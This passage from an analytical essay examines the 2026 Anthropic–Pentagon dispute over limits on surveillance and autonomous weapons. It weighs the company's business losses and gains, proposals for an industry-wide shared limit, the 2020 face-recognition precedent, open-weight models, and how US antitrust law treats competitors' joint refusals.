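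Hegseth did not carry out the threat to use the Defense Production Act, so it remains untested. Meanwhile, a presidential memorandum in June barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. A developer that wants a restriction will have to get it into the contract or the model before deployment, because it will have little leverage afterward.

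### The losses

The Department canceled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. Civilian agencies reacted within hours of Trump's post. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its platform for agencies, and State Department staff received an internal message "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. The Treasury and the Departments of Veterans Affairs and Homeland Security also cut off or suspended access in the following days.

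Anthropic's business with private customers also suffered. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defense. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were afraid or confused about being associated with it, and investors raised similar concerns. In the ruling, Lin did not name any investor that withdrew.

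Anthropic told the court that if all the measures took full effect, its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected with the Department would fall by 50 to 100 percent, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of the lost award. The government offered no evidence against these figures, but they are a plaintiff's forecast of its own losses. Reuters reported in September that, according to Anthropic, the designation "has cost it billions of dollars in lost business", a stronger claim than the forecast in Lin's ruling. The true loss is probably smaller than the forecast, because Lin's injunction lifted the broadest measures after a month.

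The forecast still matters to other developers because they must decide before a court rules. In the earlier assurance game, where a contract was worth 8, a seller needed to be 67 percent confident that its rival would keep its restrictions before keeping its own. If a seller that keeps its restrictions alone also faces a penalty of 80, ten times the value of the contract, it must be 98 percent confident. A court that reliably blocked such penalties would return the threshold to 67 percent, so the rehearing affects OpenAI's and Google's choices almost as much as Anthropic's.

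The designation also hurt other firms. Trade associations told the California court that their members had had contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and had been forced to re-engineer products containing Anthropic's work. This harm falls on companies that took no position on surveillance or weapons, and it gives every contractor a reason to prefer suppliers that are unlikely to quarrel with the Pentagon.

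Anthropic caused some of its own trouble. On February 27 Amodei wrote to employees that much of what OpenAI and the Department were saying was "just straight up lies", and that the government disfavored Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. The memo leaked within days. The government later cited it in court as evidence of hostility, although Lin found no sign that officials had known of it when they made the designation.

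Anthropic's later setbacks may have had causes unrelated to the refusal. In June, for example, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models, and developers in India lost access overnight. Constantin mentions that order without connecting it to the refusal.

### The gains

The clearest gain was attention. By early September, Amodei's February 26 statement had drawn 16.7 million views on X, and the company's reply to Hegseth two days later had drawn 17.9 million, according to counts Popular AI reproduced. Views do not measure approval, but the backlash against OpenAI also helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store, so some of the people paying attention tried the product.

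Those downloads are the best evidence that refusing won customers, because they came within days of a visible event. But an app's rank depends on how it compares with other apps over a short period, and many people who download a free app never pay for it. If OpenAI had also refused, there would have been no backlash, and Anthropic might have gained very little.

This complicates the assurance game, in which a seller that holds alone gets nothing and two sellers that both give way get 4 each. If holding alone also attracted new private customers worth 5, a seller would do better to hold whatever its rival did. A lone refusal could then be good business, even though the buyer gets what it wants from the other seller and the limit disappears from the government's contracts. The threatened penalty makes holding less attractive. If it were 80, the new customers would have to be worth more than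 84 for holding alone to be better than giving way.

The evidence on Anthropic's business as a whole comes from the government, whose lawyers cited April and June reports of growing revenue, and a rise in the company's valuation, to argue that the designation had done no real harm. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after her injunction had removed most of the pressure. The growth is equally weak evidence that refusing helped the business. Anthropic announced its Mythos model on April 7, and demand for a much better model could by itself explain the higher revenue. Comparing Anthropic's new customers before and after February 27 with those of a similar rival would help separate the effect of the dispute from that of the model, as would asking the new customers why they came.

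The growth at least rules out the worst forecasts. The government set out to isolate Anthropic in February, but by April it was discussing how to work with the company on Mythos. Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17, and according to press reports around that time, NASA was starting to use the model. Anthropic had also committed substantial resources to securing critical software, at no cost to national security customers. The model's capability probably did more than Anthropic's principles to restore its access to government, and a developer with a weaker model might have remained shut out.

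By September, Reuters was describing Anthropic's stock market listing as "highly anticipated", although the company complained that the designation had damaged its reputation ahead of the offering. A group of values-led investors, including the Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation, openly backed the refusal by supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

The D.C. Circuit listed 15 outside briefs supporting Anthropic and one, from Thayer, supporting the government. Anthropic's supporters included retired senior officers, former judges, Catholic theologians, civil liberties organizations and employees of OpenAI and Google. Such broad support could help a company recruit staff and defend itself in Congress, but Anthropic still lost the case.

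The effect on Anthropic's staff is harder to judge. The company told the California court that dropping the two restrictions would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". If its employees agree, some might have left had it dropped them, and keeping those employees would be a benefit of refusing. The resignation at OpenAI over its Pentagon deal suggests that the risk was real, but one resignation at a rival is little evidence of how many people would have left Anthropic, or how many have joined it because it refused.

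## Proposals for a limit that all developers would share

If every capable developer kept the same restriction, the Pentagon could no longer avoid it by signing with a competitor. Employees at Google and OpenAI saw this before Hegseth's deadline and urged their companies to refuse together, but OpenAI signed a day later. Several people have since proposed parts of a shared limit, though nobody seems to have proposed a complete one.

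### The open letter, the memo and the court brief

On February 26, 2026, the day before the deadline, employees of Google and OpenAI were signing an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to get the two companies to agree to what Anthropic had refused, by making each afraid that the other would give in. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) quoted their central argument: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." The employees asked the companies' leaders to put aside their differences and keep refusing.

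About 200 people had signed by that evening, more than 160 of them from Google. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, put the number at nearly 900 on March 10. The highest published count was almost a thousand, in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Google's parent company employed nearly 200,000 people and OpenAI fewer than 10,000, so the signers were about half a percent of the combined workforce. They may have had more influence than their share of the workforce if many were AI researchers, who are hard to replace. In a separate letter, more than 100 Google AI employees asked Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, for the same limits on Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*.

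The open letter treats the problem as an assurance game, in which companies will refuse if they know their rivals are refusing. But knowing rivals' positions helps only if those rivals are refusing. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI had opened talks on Wednesday, so a Google executive who knew this on Thursday would have had less reason to refuse.

That evening Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company shared Anthropic's red lines on mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. He called the dispute "an issue for the whole industry". Axios wrote in *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* that the Pentagon would find it much harder to replace Claude if Google took the same position. But Altman also wrote that OpenAI would look for its own classified deal. He wanted a contract covering every use except those that were unlawful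 or "unsuited to cloud deployments", such as domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons.

When Altman announced the deal on Friday night, he asked the Department to offer "these same terms to all AI companies", in a post quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI in talks with Pentagon after Anthropic blowup* (2026). OpenAI said it had also asked the government to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic. By then OpenAI had agreed to the deal and had little left to bargain with, so the request to offer all companies the same terms would have carried more weight as a condition of signing.

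The employees' last joint effort was in court. On March 9, hours after Anthropic sued, Google and OpenAI staff filed a brief supporting it. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* counted 37 signers, including Dean, all acting in a personal capacity. They warned that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's competitiveness. They also argued that developers' own limits are a safeguard while public law is missing, as Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*. Employees of both companies later filed a brief in the federal appeals court as well, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Google employees support Anthropic's AI 'red lines'*. The briefs defended Anthropic's right to refuse but did not commit Google or OpenAI to refusing anything.

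### Why no joint refusal followed

OpenAI and Anthropic used the same words for their red lines but meant different things by them. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) noted that OpenAI's original deal did not explicitly prohibit collecting Americans' publicly available information, which Anthropic considered essential to preventing mass surveillance. The companies also disagreed about method. Altman said in a question session on X that Anthropic seemed more focused on specific prohibitions, while OpenAI was comfortable citing existing law. If he could have only one kind of protection, he would "clearly rather rely on technical safeguards" than on documents, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic*. To refuse terms jointly, the companies would have needed to agree on a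 text defining their limits, and they had not done so.

OpenAI and Anthropic apparently did not discuss a shared limit either. OpenAI felt that antitrust law prevented it from consulting Anthropic about terms, according to thezvi's blog post *A Tale of Three Contracts*, which draws on public and private sources. If the two had talked, OpenAI could have asked for the March 2 promise on purchased data before it signed, and Anthropic would have known how much the Department might concede.

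Time was also short. The employees were asking two large companies to agree on a common position within a day, while the Pentagon was threatening to punish the one company that had already taken a position. Altman later admitted that OpenAI had negotiated its deal too fast.

Still, more time or better information would probably not have been enough. OpenAI wanted a deal and believed its technical controls could protect its red lines, so it had no reason to join a refusal. Google's position was less clear. Its chief executive did not sign the letter, and two months later the company accepted the lawful-use standard despite further staff protests. Google gave up its drone-footage work after the successful protest of 2018, but Nolan reports that Amazon and Microsoft took it over, which is the outcome the 2026 letter was meant to prevent.

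### Designs for a shared limit

A shared limit could take at least five forms. The table lists them from loosest to tightest.

| Design | Who commits | How others can check | What a defector loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate public pledges | Each developer, to the public | They can read the pledge but seldom the contract | Reputation, and perhaps some staff |
| A model contract clause | Each developer that adopts it | They can compare published contracts with the standard text | The approval of the body that wrote the clause |
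| Equal terms for every vendor | The buyer | Vendors can compare their contracts, if the buyer lets them | Vendors' trust, or a legal claim if the promise is in the contracts |
| Limits imposed by cloud providers or integrators | The few companies that host or connect the models | The provider has records of its own customers, which outsiders cannot see | Reputation, though it may gain the customers others turn away |
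| A signed agreement | The developers, to one another | An inspector, if the agreement provides for one | Whatever penalty the agreement sets |

**Public pledges.** The open letter in effect asked developers for separate pledges, and Altman's memo was one. Such pledges have a poor record on weapons. In 2018 Google DeepMind and Elon Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*, promising not to take part in or support the development of such weapons. By 2026 Google had accepted the lawful-use standard and Musk's xAI had bid in the Pentagon's drone-software contest. Neither step necessarily broke the pledge, because autonomous drone software doesn't have to choose human targets, but the pledge didn't make anyone responsible for checking compliance.

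Altman's promises show a similar difficulty. According to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026), he said OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because "it violates the Constitution". That promise goes further than OpenAI's published contract language. Employees and customers can hold him to it only if they learn what the Department is doing and agree with him about what counts as mass surveillance.

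A standards body could write a model clause once, without a deadline, and developers could then insert it in their contracts. The closest existing effort is a project of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and the UN human rights office, which UNIDIR (2026) launched at a summit on military AI. Khotcholava (2026) made the case for the project in October in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, arguing that governments need a shared framework for how companies behave because companies make the design choices that shape military AI long before anyone deploys it.

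UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* is to consist of voluntary principles and practical guidelines, which should also show governments what responsible procurement looks like. Contributing to it does not imply endorsement or create a binding commitment. The named contributors include Microsoft, which has since accepted "lawful operational use" on the Pentagon's classified networks. Others chose to remain anonymous. Such guidelines could restrict a use only after being turned into contract language.

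Drafting a model clause would be worth the trouble. thezvi reproduces an exercise in which Brad Carson, the former Army under secretary, imagines how a hostile government lawyer would read OpenAI's March 2 wording. The lawyer says that "surveillance" under foreign intelligence law means intercepting communications, so analyzing purchased location data doesn't count, and that "tracking" and "monitoring" imply following a target over time. On this reading, a single search for everyone in Tulsa who had a Samsung phone near a certain street on March 2 would be allowed. A model clause could close these gaps by defining a forbidden search by the data it uses and the people it covers.

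The Department, however, already has its own model clause, the "any lawful use" language in Hegseth's January memorandum. Lawfare points out that the memorandum's call for models without restrictive usage policies also covers the safeguards vendors build into their systems. A developer that inserted an industry clause would be asking officials to disobey the memorandum. Officials would probably strike the clause unless most of the vendors they wanted insisted on it.

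Altman's request for equal terms would require the Department, as the buyer, to give every vendor the best limits it gave any of them. The Department could then no longer use private concessions to play vendors off against each other, and limits won by one company would protect the rest. But the Department would also have a reason to concede less, because each concession would apply to every vendor.

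Terms that apply equally to every developer can be strict or loose. Michael also wanted every lab on the same terms, and he wanted those terms to be "all lawful uses". Google's contract suggests that Altman's request at least partly failed, because its reported terms are looser than OpenAI's on both surveillance and the control of filters. Either the Department did not offer Google the terms it had given OpenAI, or Google did not want them. Other vendors can't tell which, because the contracts are secret.

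The Department planned a working group of AI labs, cloud companies and its own officials, according to OpenAI. Vendors could use the group to ask for a common minimum set of restrictions, although the Department, the customer they wanted to restrict, would run the meetings.

A handful of cloud providers and integrators host or connect the models that the military uses. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared the Pentagon's main cloud contract since 2022, and Palantir connects models to Maven. A limit set by these companies could cover models from many developers, including open-weight models running on their servers. Nobody seems to have proposed such a joint limit on the Pentagon. OpenAI's cloud-only rule comes closest, but it covers only OpenAI's models.

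Microsoft has enforced a limit of this kind on another military. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated using only its own business records, and in September it cut off some of the unit's storage and AI services. So a cloud provider can act against a military customer without reading its files. But Microsoft acted only after journalists had exposed the program, and the Guardian's sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon, a rival cloud provider.

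The companies that could impose such a limit on the Pentagon appear to have little wish to do so. All four cloud companies accepted "lawful operational use" terms in May.

Before the deadline, Just Security came closest to proposing a signed agreement when it called on the leading companies to reject the Pentagon's demand together. After OpenAI signed, The Decoder argued that the company should have drawn the same lines alongside Google and Anthropic. It said xAI would have stayed out, but that xAI's technology wasn't good enough for this to matter much. Neither article describes a contract between the companies or a penalty for leaving.

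A signed agreement without a penalty is little more than a shared pledge. In 2018, 34 technology companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord and promised not to help governments launch cyberattacks against innocent citizens and businesses, but the accord set no fine for breaking the promise. A stronger agreement could require each developer to pay a deposit that it would lose by accepting forbidden terms. This could make it worthwhile for even a developer tempted to undercut the others to keep to the limit. The companies would also need an inspector with clearances to read classified contracts, which the government grants. This design would do the most to stop substitution, but it also carries the greatest legal risk because competitors would be agreeing on which terms to refuse.

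The Frontier Model Forum is an existing group that might host one of these designs, though it has published no common rule on military customers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. xAI was not among those six companies. The forum works on the safety of advanced models, especially biological and cyber risks, and its members have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

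The other candidate is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9, 2026, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed along with seven other companies and six countries. The US and Google did not sign. The signers committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). A government could use a signer's model for mass surveillance without the signer breaking either commitment. The Call does show that OpenAI and Anthropic can sign the same text when a government invites them.

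### Face recognition in June 2020

Three large technology companies limited sales of face recognition to the police within four days of each other, with no known agreement. They acted two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, when protests against police racism had spread across the United States. Researchers had also found that some face recognition systems made more mistakes on people with darker skin.

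On June 8 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress in a letter that the company no longer offered general-purpose face recognition software to the police or anyone else. On June 10 Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of Rekognition, its image-analysis service, and said it hoped Congress would use the year to write rules. It made an exception for groups that look for missing children and trafficking victims. On June 11 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company did not sell the technology to US police departments and would not do so until there was a national law "grounded in human rights".

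These were separate promises of different lengths, but each company could see what the earlier ones had done before it spoke. In February 2026 the sequence ran the other way, and each company that signed made it harder for the next to refuse. The police also had no way to punish IBM, whereas the government moved against Anthropic on the day of its deadline. The business at stake was small. Microsoft said it had no police customers for the product, and IBM was not a major supplier.

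The police kept buying face recognition from other companies. Specialists such as NEC and Idemia stayed in the market, as did Clearview AI, which had built a database of billions of photographs from the internet. In 2023 Clearview's chief executive told the BBC that the company had run nearly a million searches for US police. The withdrawal of the other three companies probably changed nothing for many departments, because those departments were already using another supplier.

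The limits have lasted better than one might expect. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in May 2021, and in 2024 Microsoft's rules for its Azure OpenAI service barred US police departments from using it for face recognition. Congress has not passed the national law that Microsoft was waiting for, and neither company has announced an end to its limit. But it is less clear what the limits cover. In 2023 IBM won a contract worth about £55 million to build a biometrics platform for the British government, which included face matching. IBM said this was not the general-purpose software it had given up. In early 2024 a Justice Department inventory showed that the FBI was starting a project with Amazon's Rekognition. The inventory described searching images for things like weapons and explosives, while Amazon's pause covers police use of face comparison in criminal investigations.

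All three limits therefore survived in the companies' own terms but did little to stop police use of the technology. Limits that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all kept might do more, because the Pentagon had few good alternatives to those three in February 2026, whereas the police already had capable specialist suppliers. But they would also be much more expensive to keep, and the 2020 case is little evidence of whether companies will keep a limit that costs them a large customer.

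### A private veto over elected government

Anthropic could answer the charge that it was dictating to the military by pointing out that the Department was free to buy elsewhere. Developers could not say this if they all refused the same uses. A shared limit works by removing the alternatives, and to that extent it takes a decision away from officials who answer to voters. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had already said of Anthropic that the military would not let companies dictate operational decisions, according to Invezz's *Anthropic-Pentagon standoff unites industry, exposes AI's new fault lines*. His case would be stronger against four companies acting together. The Decoder, which favored a joint refusal, conceded that it was fair to ask whether companies should have this power in a democracy.

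In their court brief, the employees reply that the limits fill a gap in the law. Congress has not said whether the military may build a fully autonomous weapon around a language model, so a developer that declines to help is not overruling Congress, which could later settle the question either way. A shared limit would be closer to a delay than a veto if it were written to end when Congress acts, as Microsoft's was in 2020.

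This reply is stronger on weapons than on surveillance, because Congress has considered the government's purchases of personal data. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never voted on it. One can call that a gap in the law, or say that the elected legislature looked at the practice and left it legal. Developers that forbid it together would be imposing a rule that Congress had not enacted.

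Even so, "veto" overstates the developers' power. The government could still analyze the data with other software, train its own model or ask Congress for the power to compel a sale. But it depends on private companies more than it used to. Rear Admiral Lorin Selby, a former chief of naval research quoted by Invezz, observed that the state drove the development of nuclear propulsion, stealth and GPS, whereas the commercial sector now leads in AI. A joint refusal by companies that own the most advanced technology has more force than a refusal by the contractors who built submarines to the Navy's designs.

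The strength of the objection depends on the limit's design and scope. Two narrow bans, published in full and set to expire when Congress legislates, leave the final decision with elected officials. A standing agreement that let developers vote among themselves to add forbidden uses would take that decision away from elected officials, and the Department would be right to resist it.

### Open-weight models as the way out

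The government may not even need a company's consent, because it can run an open-weight model, which the developer can neither monitor nor withdraw. Open-weight models are somewhat worse than the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that on December 3 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

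The Pentagon would presumably avoid a Chinese model for classified work, so six months is the more relevant figure. Replacing Claude took the Pentagon more than seven months. If every closed developer refused tomorrow, it could therefore get a model as good as today's best closed ones in less time than it took to change suppliers in 2026. It would still have to install and adapt the model, which may have weaknesses that matter in military work but don't show up in benchmark scores. But the Pentagon made do with Excel during a war, so these are modest obstacles.

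The gap also matters less for the restricted uses than for most others. Combining purchased location records into profiles of millions of people requires a cheap and reasonably accurate model, and one from last spring would probably be good enough. A drone that must work without a radio link needs a model small enough to run on board, and the largest closed models are not suited to that. Under a shared limit on closed models, the military would still have adequate tools for these tasks, though perhaps not the best ones.

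Developers could try to put the limit in the license for their model weights. Meta did so with its Llama models, whose terms prohibited military use. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had used a Llama model to build a military tool. Meta called this unauthorized, but it could not take the model back. A few days later, it opened Llama to US national security agencies and their contractors.

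A shared limit would therefore have to include the companies that publish model weights, and they are moving away from one. In July 2026 Microsoft organized a letter defending open-weight models. It was signed by 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, and OpenAI joined later. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison read the letter as an attempt to head off federal restrictions on such models. The signers warned that relying on a small number of closed models creates single points of failure, which is close to Michael's complaint about depending on Claude. The letter suggests that these companies can act together publicly when it suits their business.

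Open-weight models weaken the objection that a shared limit gives developers a veto as much as they weaken the limit itself. A government that can download an adequate model loses a supplier's help and some months of progress, but keeps the power to decide. Developers acting together can still withhold their newest models and the work of their engineers, who adapt models to military systems and fix them when they fail. The Department valued the engineers' help enough to write it into its contracts with all four of the original developers.

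## How antitrust law treats competitors who refuse the same terms

Any American AI developer may refuse to sell its model for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, even if all the others refuse at the same time. But agreeing with each other to refuse exposes them to liability under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 antitrust statute that prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade".

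*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private parties as those who can bring an antitrust case. Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. Private plaintiffs who prove a loss collect three times the amount, and each company in the conspiracy is liable for all of it. The federal government can also sue for triple damages when it is the injured customer, so if developers jointly refused the Pentagon's terms, the government would be both the alleged victim and the prosecutor.

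### What a plaintiff must prove

The plaintiff first has to prove an agreement between separate companies. A wink can be enough, if the evidence shows that the companies reached an understanding. The agreement must also restrain trade. Every contract does that to some extent, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has read the statute as condemning only unreasonable restraints. (The restraint must also affect interstate or foreign commerce, which is easy to show for a Pentagon AI contract.)

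Courts use two main tests to decide whether an agreement is unreasonable. Under the per se rule, a court condemns an agreement without weighing its benefits. This rule normally covers agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, and the defendants can't argue that their prices were fair or their cause was good. The rule of reason covers most other agreements. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition, often by showing that the defendants had market power, the ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing too many customers. The defendants then explain how the agreement helps competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefits. Courts sometimes shorten this analysis to a "quick look" when the harm would be obvious to anyone with a basic understanding of economics.

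If AI developers jointly refused "all lawful uses" terms, that would be a group boycott, which is an agreement among competitors not to deal with a buyer or supplier, or to deal only on agreed terms. Courts have condemned some group boycotts per se and judged others under the rule of reason, so classifying the refusal as a group boycott doesn't determine which test applies.

### Matching policies and inferred agreements

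The leading case on parallel conduct is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell Atlantic Corporation v. William Twombly* (2007). After Congress opened local telephone service to competition in 1996, customers sued the regional companies that dominated it, alleging that they had all obstructed new entrants and stayed out of one another's territories. The complaint quoted one chief executive as saying that moving into a neighboring company's territory could bring in quick money, "but that doesn't make it right".

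The Court ordered the case dismissed by seven votes to two. Companies in a concentrated market watch each other and often make the same choice, and this "conscious parallelism" is not illegal in itself. A complaint has to contain facts that suggest an agreement. Each company had its own reasons to resist newcomers and stay in its home market, and the executive's remark did not change that. Justice Stevens dissented, arguing that the plaintiffs had alleged an agreement outright and that the executive should at least have had to explain the remark under oath.

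Google could copy Anthropic's usage policy word for word without breaking antitrust law, even if it did so because it expected OpenAI to copy it too.

The Supreme Court once inferred agreements more readily. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the manager of two Texas theater chains sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients. He asked them to withhold their better films from theaters that would later show them for less than 25 cents or in double features. The distributors largely complied. The Court inferred a conspiracy because each distributor knew the others had received the same request and each risked losing business if it complied alone. Faegre Drinker's *If It Takes Two to Tango, Do They Conspire?* (2007) describes how this case and a later one implied that parallel conduct alone could sometimes prove a conspiracy, until the Court retreated from that position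 in 1954. The federal agencies still relied on *Interstate Circuit* in 2025 in a case about coal, according to Arnold & Porter's *The FTC and DOJ Weigh In on the Applicability of Antitrust Laws* (2025).

Plaintiffs also look for conduct that would make no sense for a company acting alone. A seller that would keep its restrictions whatever its rivals did, as Anthropic apparently would, has an innocent explanation for keeping them. But in the earlier table for the assurance game, a seller got nothing by keeping its restrictions alone and 10 if its rival kept them too. A plaintiff would ask why that seller was confident enough to keep them. The seller would have a good answer if it had relied on its rival's published policy, but a call between their general counsels would badly damage its defense.

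The Second Circuit (2010) let a complaint against the major record labels go ahead because it alleged more than parallel pricing. The complaint said the labels controlled most digital music, ran joint ventures to sell it, and used contract clauses guaranteeing each label terms as good as any other label received. Altman's request that the Department offer every developer the same terms was harmless as a public request to a buyer. But if several developers demanded equal-terms clauses, a plaintiff could cite them as evidence of a common plan.

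### The lawyers who refused government work

The closest precedent for a joint refusal to sell to government is *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1990. The FTC's *Brief For The Federal Trade Commission* gives the agency's account of the facts. The District of Columbia paid private lawyers to defend people who could not afford a lawyer. About 100 "regulars" did most of this work, and their pay had been $30 an hour in court and $20 out of court since 1970. They lobbied unsuccessfully for more. In August 1983 they signed a petition promising to take no new cases without a substantial raise, and they stopped taking new cases on September 6.

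The public defenders could not keep up, and within ten days their leaders believed the system was about to collapse. The city council voted unanimously for a raise on September 20, and the lawyers returned the next day. An administrative judge later dismissed the FTC's complaint, finding that nobody had been harmed because some city officials had wanted to pay more anyway, but the FTC overruled him.

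All nine justices rejected the lawyers' claim that the First Amendment completely protected their boycott, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association (1990)*. Six of them also applied the per se rule, so the FTC did not have to prove that the lawyers had market power. It made no difference that the buyer was a government, or that better pay might have given poor defendants better lawyers.

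The Court stressed that the lawyers wanted money, whereas developers who insisted on the two restrictions would not be asking the Pentagon to pay more. That is their best ground for distinguishing the case, but the restrictions could still have the same effect as a price increase. In the earlier example, unrestricted terms were worth $100 million to the buyer. If every seller withdrew those terms and kept its price, the buyer would be as badly off as if they had all raised their prices by $100 million. The Supreme Court reasoned in roughly this way in *Catalano v. Target Sales* (1980), where beer wholesalers in Fresno had agreed to stop giving retailers interest-free credit. It treated credit as part of the price and held the agreement illegal per se. A developer would answer that a use restriction is a feature of the product, like a speed limiter on a truck. No court seems to have decided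 whether such a restriction should be treated as part of the price or as a product feature.

*Paramount Famous Lasky* (1930) is an older case that more closely resembles competitors adopting a shared clause. Ten film distributors that controlled about 60 percent of the business agreed to rent films to theaters only on a standard contract that required arbitration of disputes. The Court struck down the agreement, although it accepted that arbitration might suit the industry well. The decision predates the modern tests, so a court today might reach the same result by different reasoning.

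### Safety as a defense

Anthropic objects to autonomous weapons on the grounds that the models aren't reliable enough. The National Society of Professional Engineers made a very similar argument when the government sued over its ethics code, which forbade members to discuss prices with a customer until the customer had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competitive bidding would push engineers to do cheap work that endangered the public. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), calling it "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under the rule of reason, a court asks whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, not whether competition is a good idea in that industry.

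A lawyer for the developers would therefore have to show that the joint refusal made the market for models work better. That is much harder than proving that language models make bad weapons, which would not be enough. The Court accepted that ethical rules can sometimes promote competition, and it said that the association could seek permission for a narrower guideline against deceptively low bids. By analogy, developers might safely agree to publish their models' error rates on target recognition in a common format, because this would help the Pentagon choose among them.

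A group of Indiana dentists made another version of the safety argument. Insurers wanted to see X-rays before paying for treatment, and the dentists agreed among themselves not to send them, claiming that insurers who relied on X-rays alone would make poor decisions about patients' care. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule but still condemned the agreement, because competitors had jointly withheld something their customers wanted and could show no benefit to competition. The case may be the best guide to how a court would treat the two restrictions. The Pentagon, like the insurers, wants a fuller service than the sellers think it should have, and a court might condemn an agreement among the sellers even if it didn't apply the per se rule.

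### Political boycotts

Developers might have a stronger defense if they argued that their refusal was political. In 1966 Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began boycotting white-owned stores after local officials failed to meet demands that included desegregating public facilities and hiring Black police officers. The merchants sued and won $1.25 million in the state courts. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court reversed, holding that the First Amendment protected the nonviolent parts of the boycott.

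A joint refusal over domestic surveillance would also be about other people's rights. But the Mississippi boycotters in *Claiborne Hardware* were customers seeking equal treatment, not competing sellers. The lawyers in Washington relied on that case eight years later and failed because they stood to gain financially. Developers turning down Pentagon money would have a better claim to be acting on principle, but an agreement would protect each of them from losing the contract to a rival with looser terms, and a court could call that a commercial advantage. The Supreme Court doesn't appear to have decided an antitrust case about a boycott by competing sellers who sought nothing for themselves.

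Antitrust law treats joint lobbying much more leniently than joint refusals to work. Under the *Noerr* doctrine, named after a 1961 case about railroads that campaigned for laws against truckers, competitors may together ask government for a rule that restrains trade. In its brief in the lawyers' case, the FTC accepted that the lawyers could lobby jointly for higher fees, as they had early in 1983. They broke the law when they withheld their work to get those fees. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could therefore jointly ask Congress to ban fully autonomous weapons, but they could not agree to refuse the Pentagon until Congress did. Jointly lobbying the Pentagon itself would be riskier, because some lower courts deny this protection when companies lobby a government body that is acting as a customer.

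### Boycotts and standards

*Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) is the most helpful of the boycott cases for developers. A buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply stores expelled a member without a hearing, and the member called this a boycott. The Supreme Court refused to apply the per se rule, which it said usually covers boycotts in which companies try to cut a competitor off from suppliers or customers it needs. Those companies often have market power or control something essential to competing, and have no plausible efficiency to justify the boycott. A joint refusal of the Pentagon's terms would not fit this pattern, because the Pentagon is a customer, not a competitor. However, the cooperative's members had joined together to buy and store goods more cheaply, and developers who did nothing together except refuse would have no such efficiency to show.

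*Allied Tube* (1988) concerned an industry standard, the National Fire Protection Association's model electrical code, which many state and local governments turn into law. In 1980 the association's members were to vote on whether to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join and vote against it, and the proposal failed 394 to 390. A maker of plastic conduit sued and won $3.8 million in damages before tripling. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict and noted that a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or buy certain products. Courts tolerate private standards because they can bring real benefits, but only if the process keeps companies with a stake in the outcome from rigging it.

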